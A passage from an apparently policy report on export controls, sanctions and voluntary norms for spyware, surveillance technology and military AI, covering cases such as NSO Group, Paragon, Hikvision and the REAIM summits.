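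The Commerce Department received almost 300 comments. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording "overbroad" and "vague" and expected it to affect his research (Bratus (2015)). Companies that sell penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a client's network, faced a licence requirement for their ordinary tools. The department said it expected to grant broad licences for some customers and countries, but researchers would have had to rely on officials to grant them.

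Human rights groups had wanted controls on spyware but also depended on researchers to find it. A joint submission published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) asked the department to narrow the rule while still trying to stop sales to repressive governments.

### Renegotiating the text

Rewriting the American draft would not have been enough, because part of the problem was in the Wassenaar text itself. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to remove the controls on intrusion software. The government added industry experts to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. That December the other members rejected most of what the Americans wanted.

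The United States tried again in 2017, under a new president, and got three changes. The entry on tools now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, which described an attacker's equipment more precisely. Members also exempted technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and software that only delivers ordinary updates with the owner's permission.

The Commerce Department then took almost four years to publish a new rule, in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, and officials issued a final version that May. The European Union had put the original entries on its own list in 2015, so US and EU controls differed for about seven years despite the shared list. The delay did improve the rule. The 2021 version drew only 12 comments, most of which asked for clarification or smaller changes.

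### What the American rule controls

The entry on network surveillance is narrow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), a system must work on a large network, such as a national internet backbone, and must do all of the following:

- analyse the traffic at the level of applications, such as email or video calls;
- extract content and metadata, such as messages and who sent them;
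- index what it extracts;
- search the data for particular people, using identifying details; and
- map the relationships of a person or group.

This entry does not cover a system that does everything except map relationships, although an older American control on secret listening devices might. The entry also excludes products designed for marketing or for managing network quality.

Most exports of controlled tools don't need an individual licence, because the rule includes a broad exception for legitimate security work. Whether the exception applies depends on the country, the customer and what the customer will do with the tool.

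| Proposed export | Individual licence needed under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Network-testing tool for a French bank to use on its own systems | No |
| The same tool, for a Chinese government agency | Yes |
| Technical details of a flaw, for the foreign company that will fix it | No |
| Hacking tool for Mexican police to use on suspects' phones | Yes |
| Any controlled tool, for a customer in Iran | Yes |

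The Mexican case needs a licence because an exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will break into a system without permission from its owner or operator, which is what police spyware does. The test may work less well for network surveillance, because a state-owned telephone company could give permission to monitor everyone on its network. Separate limits on sales to governments would still apply to many of these deals, including any with China or Saudi Arabia.

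In the final rule, officials also closed a loophole by applying the same ban on unauthorised break-ins to the exception for encryption products (Federal Register, 2022). Otherwise, an exporter might have added encryption to a hacking tool to use that looser exception.

The department expected only about 170 extra licence applications a year, with a total paperwork cost of $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure. With so few applications, the rule seems to spare defenders most of the burden they feared in 2015, but it also reaches only a small part of the surveillance trade. Neither entry covers cameras or facial recognition software.

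### A code of conduct for licensing

The Wassenaar Arrangement was not well suited to protecting human rights, because its purpose is to prevent dangerous build-ups of arms and Russia can block any change to its control lists. In December 2021, at the first Summit for Democracy, the United States launched a separate effort, the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct, published on 30 March 2023.

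The United States and 23 other governments endorsed the code, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023). Most were European, and the rest were Australia, Canada, Ecuador, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The code reached a few countries outside Wassenaar, namely Albania, Ecuador, Kosovo and North Macedonia. But Israel, India and Italy, where much of the spyware industry is based, did not endorse it.

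Suppose a company in one of these countries wants to sell a foreign interior ministry a system that maps people's contacts from their phone records. Under the *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), the licensing officer should get enough information from the company to judge whether the ministry might use the system to abuse human rights, for example by tracking dissidents. The officer should also seek assurances that the ministry won't misuse the system or pass it on. Other governments may have shared warnings about the ministry that would help.

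After that, the officer's government decides. The code refers to an "unacceptable risk" of abuse but doesn't define it. It has no list of banned customers, and it doesn't require a government to refuse a sale or to check later whether the buyer kept its word. It also doesn't stop one endorsing state from approving a sale that another has just refused. Ministries that intend to spy on journalists will readily promise not to, so their assurances offer little protection unless someone follows up.

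The United States amended its own regulations in spring 2023 to name the protection of human rights expressly as a foreign policy interest, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023). This gives officials a clear basis for listing a company over abuses even if the company poses no military threat. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department also confirmed in published guidance that it considers human rights when reviewing licence applications.

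American law firms disagreed about how much the code would matter. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) stressed that it was a two-page document with an uncertain effect on licensing. Mayer Brown (2023) thought the United States was taking it seriously, because the Commerce Department had just listed more companies over the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. Those listings are better evidence that the United States was willing to act alone than that the code influenced other countries.

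### Chinese companies and Xinjiang

The United States had begun using the Entity List this way on 9 October 2019, when it added 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional police headquarters and a police college. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, which lead the world market for surveillance cameras, and SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which make facial recognition software. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it listed the organisations for their part in "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

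By default, officials would refuse licences for exports to these organisations, but they judged some items, such as protective and medical goods, case by case. The listing did not stop Hikvision from selling cameras in Xinjiang or elsewhere.

The law firm Baker McKenzie thought the blacklisting of 28 Chinese entities over abuses in Xinjiang was the first time the Commerce Department had used its Entity List against companies for human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American-controlled goods. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to keep American technology from being used against "defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

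There are good reasons to suspect that rivalry with China was another motive for the October listings. Earlier in 2019 the United States had listed the telecoms company Huawei and several Chinese supercomputer developers, and the October listings came days before trade talks in Washington. SenseTime and Megvii were also among China's leading AI companies, so cutting off their American chips would help the United States compete regardless of any surveillance in Xinjiang. China's embassy in Washington made a broader complaint in 2026, saying it opposed turning trade and technology into "political weapons", according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

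Rivalry with China doesn't fully explain these listings, though. The 2019 listings included county police bureaus in Xinjiang, which don't compete with American companies. In 2021 the United States also listed NSO Group, a company from a friendly country, on similar grounds. The simplest explanation is that human rights and competition with China both favoured the 2019 listings, so officials didn't have to choose between them.

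Reuters reported in June 2026 that a government committee had approved more than 100 additions to the Entity List, including the AI company DeepSeek, but that the administration was holding them back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing (Miami Herald's *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*). By then the government had not updated the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). One source said some of the unlisted companies had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. If the administration will delay action against companies it considers security risks, it seems unlikely to list a camera maker over human rights alone.

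### Principles for governments that use surveillance

Export rules don't restrict technology a government already has. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) address how governments use it. The coalition, founded in 2011, is a group of governments that promotes human rights online. The United States chaired it in 2023, when its 36 members agreed on the principles by consensus. Eight more governments signed on to the principles, according to ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies*. That October, the American ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council called for safeguards on surveillance on behalf of 59 countries.

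The principles are voluntary and cover three kinds of misuse.

| Technology | What governments should not do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internet controls | Suppress human rights or unjustly limit access to information | Block messaging apps before an election |
| Video surveillance with AI | Persistently identify and monitor people without an appropriate legal basis | Follow a protester from camera to camera for weeks |
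| Analysis of large data sets | Enforce the law in a discriminatory way, or target groups such as journalists and minorities to control them | Combine travel and phone records to pick out members of a minority for questioning |

Under the principles, governments should publicly set out the legal basis for all three, arrange effective oversight and give victims a way to seek redress. A government that blocks a website, for instance, should be able to point to the law that allows it, and the site's owner should be able to challenge the decision. According to the principles on data analysis, harmless facts can become sensitive once someone combines them. Governments should keep only the data they need, check for biased results and make contractors report misuse.

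The wording leaves a large gap because the principles are meant to apply only in the three areas, and the descriptions of those areas rely on judgments such as "unjustly" and "without an appropriate legal basis". A government that considers its cameras lawful can therefore conclude that the principles don't cover them, although it may choose to follow the principles voluntarily.

### A hard case: live facial recognition in Britain

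Britain endorsed the principles, and its police use live facial recognition. If the software finds a likely match between a passer-by and someone on a watch list of wanted people, an officer decides whether to stop the passer-by.

British courts had examined police use of facial recognition before the principles existed. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over facial recognition cameras it had used in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras, and that the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not forbid the technology, and the police resumed using it under revised policies.

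It is unclear whether the principles would have led to the same result, or applied at all. Scanning a crowd for an afternoon may not count as "persistently" monitoring anyone, though a network of permanent cameras might. London's police came closer to that in 2025, when they began a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon. It is also debatable whether the legal basis is "appropriate". When Britain endorsed the principles, it had no statute specifically on live facial recognition, and the police relied on general powers, data protection law and official guidance.

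If the principles do apply, their clause on biometric tools allows facial recognition when it is "lawful and appropriate in the circumstances". Police can argue that catching a violent suspect justifies briefly scanning passers-by, and an opponent can answer that thousands of innocent people have to pass an identity check for each arrest. The principles don't resolve this disagreement, because they don't limit the size of a watch list, restrict the crimes that justify a search, or require a judge's approval.

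The shared principles are more useful on accuracy and bias. They say that governments should test a system in conditions close to actual use and keep checking it for discriminatory effects. South Wales Police fell short of a similar standard, but it lost in court under British equality law, which is binding, unlike the principles.

Many coalition members now have much stricter laws. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even for these purposes, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Britain and the coalition's EU members can all plausibly say they follow the same Guiding Principles, so domestic law determines how often police may scan a crowd.

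### What the United States still applies in 2026

The American rules with legal force have lasted better than the voluntary commitments.

| Instrument | American position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wassenaar entries on hacking tools and network surveillance | In force through Commerce Department regulations |
| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative | No announced withdrawal, but no public sign of recent American activity |
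| Listings over Xinjiang | Hikvision, Dahua and the other main companies remain listed |
| Extension of listings to companies' affiliates | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Guiding Principles | The United States has left the coalition that published them |

The Entity List normally covers only the organisations it names, so an American supplier may be able to sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company such as Hikvision, which has many subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months.

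The existing listings are harder to undo quietly, because removing a company takes a unanimous vote of the committee that manages the list. The United States needed no such agreement to leave the Freedom Online Coalition, and gave notice in a letter to Switzerland, the coalition's chair, on 10 February 2026 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

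## Have these measures limited spyware and surveillance?

American penalties badly hurt some surveillance companies, and one promised to leave dozens of countries before it came off the Entity List. It is much less clear whether the penalties shrank the spyware market, and nobody has good enough data to say whether governments now hack fewer people. Since 2025 the United States has also eased the pressure by lifting sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, reviving its immigration agency's contract with the spyware company Paragon, and creating a programme that lets private companies hack foreign criminals on its behalf.

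### What the data can show

These measures can hurt a spyware company, or even bankrupt it, without shrinking the market or protecting people from hacking, because its customers can buy from a rival. The number of sellers can also grow while each customer hacks fewer people.

The best data are on individual companies, whose finances are partly visible in credit ratings, company registers and court testimony. The market as a whole is harder to measure because governments usually keep spyware contracts secret. Researchers therefore count the companies they can find instead of the money spent.

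Data on victims are the weakest evidence of whether these measures have limited spyware. Researchers find victims by examining phones, and companies such as Apple and WhatsApp warn users who seem to have been attacked. A rise in known victims may mean that governments are hacking more people or that researchers are checking more phones.

Counts of spyware victims can easily mislead, as WhatsApp's own figures show. NSO's Pegasus attacked about 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019. By early 2025 WhatsApp had found some 90 users targeted with Paragon's Graphite. In June 2026 its owner, Meta, accused NSO of a new campaign against fewer than 10 people, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon (Jungco, 2026, in *Meta*). The steep drop may not reflect a decline in spyware use, because the three cases involve two companies and different techniques, and they include only attacks on WhatsApp that its engineers caught.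 One heavy customer can also change the total greatly. Of the 1,223 victims from 2019 whose locations were given in a court exhibit, 456 were in Mexico.

### NSO Group

A private equity deal in 2019 valued NSO at about $1 billion. Within weeks of the Entity List announcement in November 2021, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts. The American defence contractor L3Harris negotiated to buy NSO's technology in 2022 but gave up after the White House objected. NSO cut about 100 jobs that August, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. When American investors bought the company in October 2025, press reports put the price in the tens of millions of dollars.

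Other events besides the listing contributed to this decline. In July 2021, a group of news organisations exposed the use of Pegasus to hack journalists and politicians. In November, Apple sued NSO, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. The failed L3Harris deal is stronger evidence of American influence, because the White House opposed it directly.

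NSO survived these measures. Its chief executive testified in 2025 that it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, but it was still spending more than $50 million a year on research. NSO had a reason to look poor, since the jury was about to set damages against it. NSO reported about 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021, and only slightly fewer customers in 31 countries in 2023.

NSO Group's customers also kept targeting people with Pegasus. In September 2023 Citizen Lab found the spyware on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society group in Washington. The attack worked on the latest version of Apple's software and didn't require the victim to click anything. In 2025 Amnesty International reported that two Serbian journalists had received Pegasus links that February, more than three years after the United States blacklisted the company.

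### Candiru, Intellexa and Sandvine

Candiru had already changed its registered name several times before the United States listed it, most recently to Saito Tech. In August 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported eight groups of servers linked to Candiru's spyware. It thought five were still active, including ones associated with Hungary and Saudi Arabia. Customers with active servers can probably still run the spyware, but the number of servers doesn't show how many people have been hacked.

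Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) report in *Mythical Beasts*, an Atlantic Council study, that Candiru also received investment from an American firm, Integrity Partners, in early 2025. They call this a contradiction in American policy. The investment was apparently legal, because the Entity List restricts exports to a company but not ownership of it.

The financial sanctions on Intellexa in March 2024 had a clearer effect at first. Recorded Future saw activity by Intellexa's Predator spyware fall after the sanctions and the publicity about the company, but it found new Predator servers about six months later, in September. In December 2025 Amnesty reported that a human rights lawyer in Pakistan had received a Predator link that summer. Google said it was warning the holders of several hundred accounts targeted by Intellexa's customers, in countries including Egypt, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

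The listing of Sandvine, a Canadian company that sells equipment for inspecting internet traffic, worked better. The Commerce Department listed it in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products to monitor the web on a mass scale and to target activists and politicians. Sandvine changed its leadership and promised to stop doing business in undemocratic countries. By that autumn it said it had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24, and the department removed it from the list in October.

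Sandvine had a good reason to cooperate because it could give up repressive customers and still sell to internet providers in democracies, which use its equipment to manage ordinary traffic. A company that sells only spyware has less other business to rely on. There appears to be no public study of whether the governments that Sandvine left have bought similar equipment from another company.

### Counting the spyware market

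The Atlantic Council's market study is the most detailed public account of who sells spyware and who funds the sellers. Its first edition, published in 2024, listed 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries. The second edition lists 561 in 46 countries and covers 1992 to 2024.

The researchers included a company only if they found public evidence that it sold spyware, such as an advertisement, a press investigation, a leak or a court record. They then searched company registers for its owners, investors, suppliers and business partners. The British and Czech registers list a company's past names and officers, but those of Israel and India, two centres of the trade, reveal little.

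Of the 130 entries that Graham and colleagues added, only 43 were new in 2024. The others were older ones that the researchers had missed the first time, so the 29% increase between the two totals does not mean the market grew by that much in a year. Few of the additions sell their own spyware.

| Type of entry added in the second edition | Number |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 55 |
| Investors | 34 |
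| Partners, including resellers and brokers | 18 |
| Suppliers | 10 |
| Subsidiaries | 7 |
| Spyware companies | 4 |
| Holding companies | 2 |

The method also makes a decline hard to detect. The researchers counted a company with no sign of activity in 2024 as active unless they found a record that it had closed, so a company that quietly stopped trading would stay in the total.

The study found that the number of American investors in spyware firms rose from 11 to 31. Israel had 26 and Italy 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. A small fund counts as much in these figures as a firm that buys a whole company. Still, the increase is fairly strong evidence that the American penalties did not deter American investors. One of the new investors, AE Industrial Partners, bought into Paragon in late 2024, while the White House was reviewing Paragon's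 contract with the immigration agency.

Graham and colleagues argue that this money undermines American policy. Lawfare argues instead that the investments give the United States a chance to exert more control over the industry. American owners are easier for American courts and regulators to reach than Israeli ones. But this helps only if the government wants to use its control, and American owners can also lobby the government. After NSO was sold, it appointed David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as its executive chairman.

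Other evidence on the size of the market is thinner. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that at least 74 governments, including at least 44 autocracies, bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. The count is cumulative, so it could not fall even if some governments stopped buying. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that includes many technology companies, concluded in *Cyber mercenaries* that efforts so far "have not succeeded in slowing the growth of the market". Its members have direct experience of spyware attacks, but their statement contains no new figures.

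### Whether sales moved to other sellers

Brokers and resellers make export rules easier to avoid. An exploit may pass through several brokers, and a reseller may rename a spyware product. For *Mythical Beasts* (2026), Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold interviewed people in the trade in late 2025, including some who had acted as intermediaries. They found that resellers often work from countries with loose rules, which helps them sell across borders. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that intermediaries have arranged sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented.

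This system predates American pressure, though. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers or brokers in Mexico alone, a network that had operated since at least 2011. Mexican government documents show that they sold Pegasus to official buyers, apparently under misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's role. By 2012, the Italian company RCS Lab was arranging sales of another firm's spyware to agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan.

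Skilled people can also move to other ventures when a company gets into trouble. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, reported that Hulio was involved in a series of cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues. The penalties on NSO therefore did not end its founders' careers, although these ventures may be entirely defensive and don't prove that the spyware trade continued under other names.

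Some companies have taken completely different names. In September 2026, two Democratic senators and a Republican congressman asked the Commerce Department to list three Indian hacking firms, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026). One of them, formerly called Appin, is now Sunkissed Organic Farms. The lawmakers accuse the firms of stealing data from thousands of Americans, often to help a client win a lawsuit. Restrictions on government purchases would not affect most of these firms' business, because they hack for private clients instead of selling spyware to governments.

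Paragon is the company most likely to have gained from NSO's troubles. It emphasised that customers used its spyware, Graphite, ethically and lawfully, which would have appealed to governments that no longer wanted to be associated with Pegasus. Then researchers confirmed that Graphite had infected the phones of Italian journalists and activists. Paragon ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies, saying that the Italian authorities had refused its help to find out whether someone had used Graphite on a journalist. Nobody outside the industry knows how many, if any, of Paragon's customers would otherwise have bought Pegasus.

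### Sales of facial recognition

Research on exports of AI surveillance is better, although it mostly measures who buys the technology and not whether American rules restrict it. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman listed 1,636 international AI deals with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 201 of the export deals for facial recognition, and American companies made 128.

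Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy the Chinese systems, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no similar pattern in purchases of American AI or other advanced Chinese technology. This makes it more likely that these governments wanted the systems for surveillance, rather than because they preferred AI or Chinese products in general.

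The study cannot show that the cameras made these governments more repressive, because a government that faces protests may buy cameras and restrict freedoms for the same reason. It also counts deals instead of cameras, so a system for one airport can count as much as one for a whole city, and it misses deals that stayed secret. The same economists found stronger evidence inside China, where local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and weather that usually encourages protests led to fewer of them where the police had bought more of the technology.

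The camera maker Hikvision is a more informative case for judging the American listings. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019, when the United States listed it, to about 92 billion in 2024. Its profit was slightly lower than in 2019, and the company might have grown faster with full access to American chips. In late 2024 Hikvision reportedly ended contracts held by five subsidiaries in Xinjiang that the United States had listed in 2023. The listings may have led to this decision, but the police had already used such systems for years.

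American rules also leave out much of what American companies sell. In 2019, Feldstein found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. A rule aimed at particular Chinese companies does not restrict the American suppliers or reduce governments' demand for cameras.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

The joint statement on spyware gives victims no way to sue spyware companies. WhatsApp could sue NSO because NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to attack WhatsApp users. WhatsApp argued that this broke US and California computer crime laws and its terms of service. It sued in October 2019 and won on liability in December 2024.

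In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 for its costs and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reported a final judgment of $4,447,190. This was less than the roughly $7 million that NSO had charged some European customers for Pegasus, according to trial evidence.

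The judge's permanent injunction, which bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users, was more threatening. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Hamilton refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal, but a year later NSO was still operating. It may have exaggerated the danger or found other ways into phones.

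The injunction has also been hard to enforce. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over the alleged new attacks. She refused on 16 October because WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had relied on testimony from a single Meta investigator, and the judge said it had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. Technology companies that explain in court how they caught an attacker may teach the attacker how to avoid detection next time, which is partly why Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024.

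Even so, the lawsuit achieved things that the voluntary measures have not. It forced NSO's managers to testify about customers, prices and losses, and it produced an order that a judge can enforce if WhatsApp brings better evidence. But the order took six years to win, protects only WhatsApp's users and does not restrict the governments that choose the targets. NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), so it could still overturn the result.

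### The immigration agency's spyware

Biden's 2023 order on commercial spyware delayed Paragon's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) by ten months, until August 2025. The contract closed on 20 January 2026, according to a federal purchasing website cited in NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

In a letter to Democratic lawmakers on 1 April, the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote that he had approved the purchase and use of a tool for investigating drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. NPR identifies the tool as commercial spyware. Lyons cited the "unprecedented lethality" of the opioid fentanyl and criminals' use of encrypted messages. He also said he had certified that using the tool complied with the 2023 order. It is unclear whether the homeland security secretary, whose certification the order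 calls for, had also approved it.

The letter did not name the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, but Access Now says the agency told Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug cases. The Department of Homeland Security says the agency has no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. But the department would not tell NPR whether agents could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, or whether the agency was using another supplier.

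Congress has had little more success in finding out. In July, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, complained that his staff had asked for briefings in December and January without getting a substantive answer. In his letter to the agency, which the committee published, he asked how many times agents had used Graphite on Americans and whether they had shared the data with other agencies or companies.

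Executive Order 14093, issued in 2023, appears to be still in force, with no public sign that Trump has revoked it. In June 2025 he amended other orders on cybersecurity but not this one (Federal Register, 2025). Lyons certified compliance with it in 2026, and Peters's letter treats it as binding. The more serious doubt is how strictly officials apply it, because they decide in secret and the only known pause under the order was temporary.

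### Lifted sanctions and a new owner for NSO

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people it had sanctioned over Intellexa: Sara Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. It gave no reason in its announcement. An official told Reuters that the three had asked the department to reconsider, as part of the normal process, and that each had shown they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

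The removals may be a success for the sanctions, which are meant to change people's behaviour. People would have little reason to leave a spyware company if the penalties lasted forever. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the three cut their ties with Intellexa. The removals came less than a month after Amnesty and Google had reported new activity by Intellexa's customers. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, remained under sanctions, along with three other people and all six companies.

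In a private deal that NSO confirmed in October 2025, an American group invested in the company and acquired control of it. Reports named the film producer Robert Simonds as the group's leader. The company said that its headquarters would stay in Israel and that Israeli regulators would still oversee it. The Israeli government therefore kept its power to decide where Pegasus is sold, even though the profits would now go to Americans.

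The American government did not remove NSO from the Entity List when the new owners took over. In June 2026 John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said NSO "is doing an amazing job making the argument that they should stay sanctioned", according to the group's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026). As with Paragon, American ownership might help NSO with only one of the 2023 order's tests, and its customers' attacks on journalists and American officials would still count against it.

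### Private companies that hack for the government

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets private American companies break into foreign computers under government direction. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) justifies this by saying that criminal groups abroad are defrauding Americans on a large scale and that the government has made too little use of private companies' skills.

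The companies can carry out "cyber surveillance operations", in which they enter a system without permission and collect information while trying to stay undetected, much as spyware does. They can also carry out "cyber effects operations", in which they disrupt or destroy a system or its data.

The memorandum contains real safeguards. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the programme and must review and approve each operation in writing. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. If a company hits an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report it. Operations aimed at Americans need whatever court approval the law requires. The departments may also require a company to deposit at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its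 contract.

But the programme can target any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, unless the group belongs to a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. Officials will assume that a group is independent unless there is "clear intelligence" that it isn't. Some criminal hackers work with their governments' security services, so a company could inadvertently enter a foreign state's computers. The programme's annual report goes to two White House officials, and the memorandum does not require the government to publish it.

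CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* concluded that the memorandum lacks key details. Officials had until mid-October to write the detailed procedures, according to a guide by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). Those procedures could determine whether the programme feeds the market the United States had been trying to shrink. Companies will need exploits and skilled hackers to take part, and the memorandum does not forbid them from selling similar tools to foreign governments.

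The memorandum does not mention the 2023 order on spyware. It says the programme must follow all applicable laws, but the order was written for agencies that buy a product and operate it themselves. If a company uses its own software to break into a phone on the Justice Department's instructions, officials could argue either way about whether the order's tests apply.

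## What happens to these norms when the United States steps back?

Other governments have kept developing norms for military AI and hacking tools without American leadership, and most countries still vote for the mildest texts. But fewer have signed the more specific ones, and no other country appears to have penalised spyware companies as heavily as the United States did.

### The REAIM summits on military AI

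The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short Call to Action. They agreed that people remain responsible for the decisions they make with military AI, and that states should write national strategies for the technology. Almost any government could agree to this without changing what its army did. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

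The Blueprint for Action, agreed in Seoul in September 2024, was more detailed. It covered legal reviews, testing, training and human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China refused, mainly because of the nuclear passage.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its text, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Neither the United States nor China signed.

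| Summit | Text | Endorsing governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The new text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is about putting the earlier principles into practice. Under it, for example, an army that buys software to recommend targets should test it for a defined use, let officers get used to it before they rely on it in operations, keep records that investigators can follow after a bad strike, and have a way to report incidents. The government could appoint a chief responsible AI officer to coordinate this work. Governments are also meant to share information about their policies and legal reviews, and to consider setting up ways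 to talk in a crisis so that a misunderstanding about AI does not escalate.

The text gives states wide latitude to do less. For example, it calls on them only to "consider" risk assessments and to share information "where consistent with national security".

### Why the United States and China did not sign

The United States does not appear to have published its reasons, and they are hard to infer from the text because most of it resembles American policy. Directive 3000.09 already requires legal reviews, realistic testing and trained operators for weapons. REAIM calls for whatever human involvement is "appropriate" given the situation and the technology, which is very close to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". This makes the A Coruña text closer to American policy on that point than the final version of the US-led Political Declaration, which had dropped the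 phrase.

Later that month, the United States did join more than 80 countries in signing a voluntary declaration on AI in New Delhi, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). That declaration emphasised innovation, whereas the A Coruña text dealt with the armed forces and took note of a UN resolution on military AI that the United States had voted against three months earlier. Either the military focus or the mention of the resolution could have been enough to deter an administration that had just dropped most talk of responsible AI from its Pentagon strategy.

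Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang's explanations for both refusals. According to Jin, the United States wants to protect its technological lead and write rules with allies instead of with China, while China objects to vague terms such as "responsible use", fears that the rules would preserve the West's lead, and wants room to catch up. Jin wrongly describes the United States as refusing "binding" rules, since the declaration was non-binding. The explanation of China's position is more plausible, but it comes from a journalist at an official newspaper, not from the government.

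China's objection to the nuclear passage in the Seoul document cannot fully explain its refusal to sign in A Coruña, because the new text does not mention nuclear weapons. But the new text builds on the Seoul document, so Chinese officials may have thought that signing it would mean indirectly accepting that passage.

Smaller countries had at least two reasons for refusing to sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitant about joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both the tension and the policies changed between Seoul and A Coruña, so the fall in signatures doesn't show how much American support mattered.

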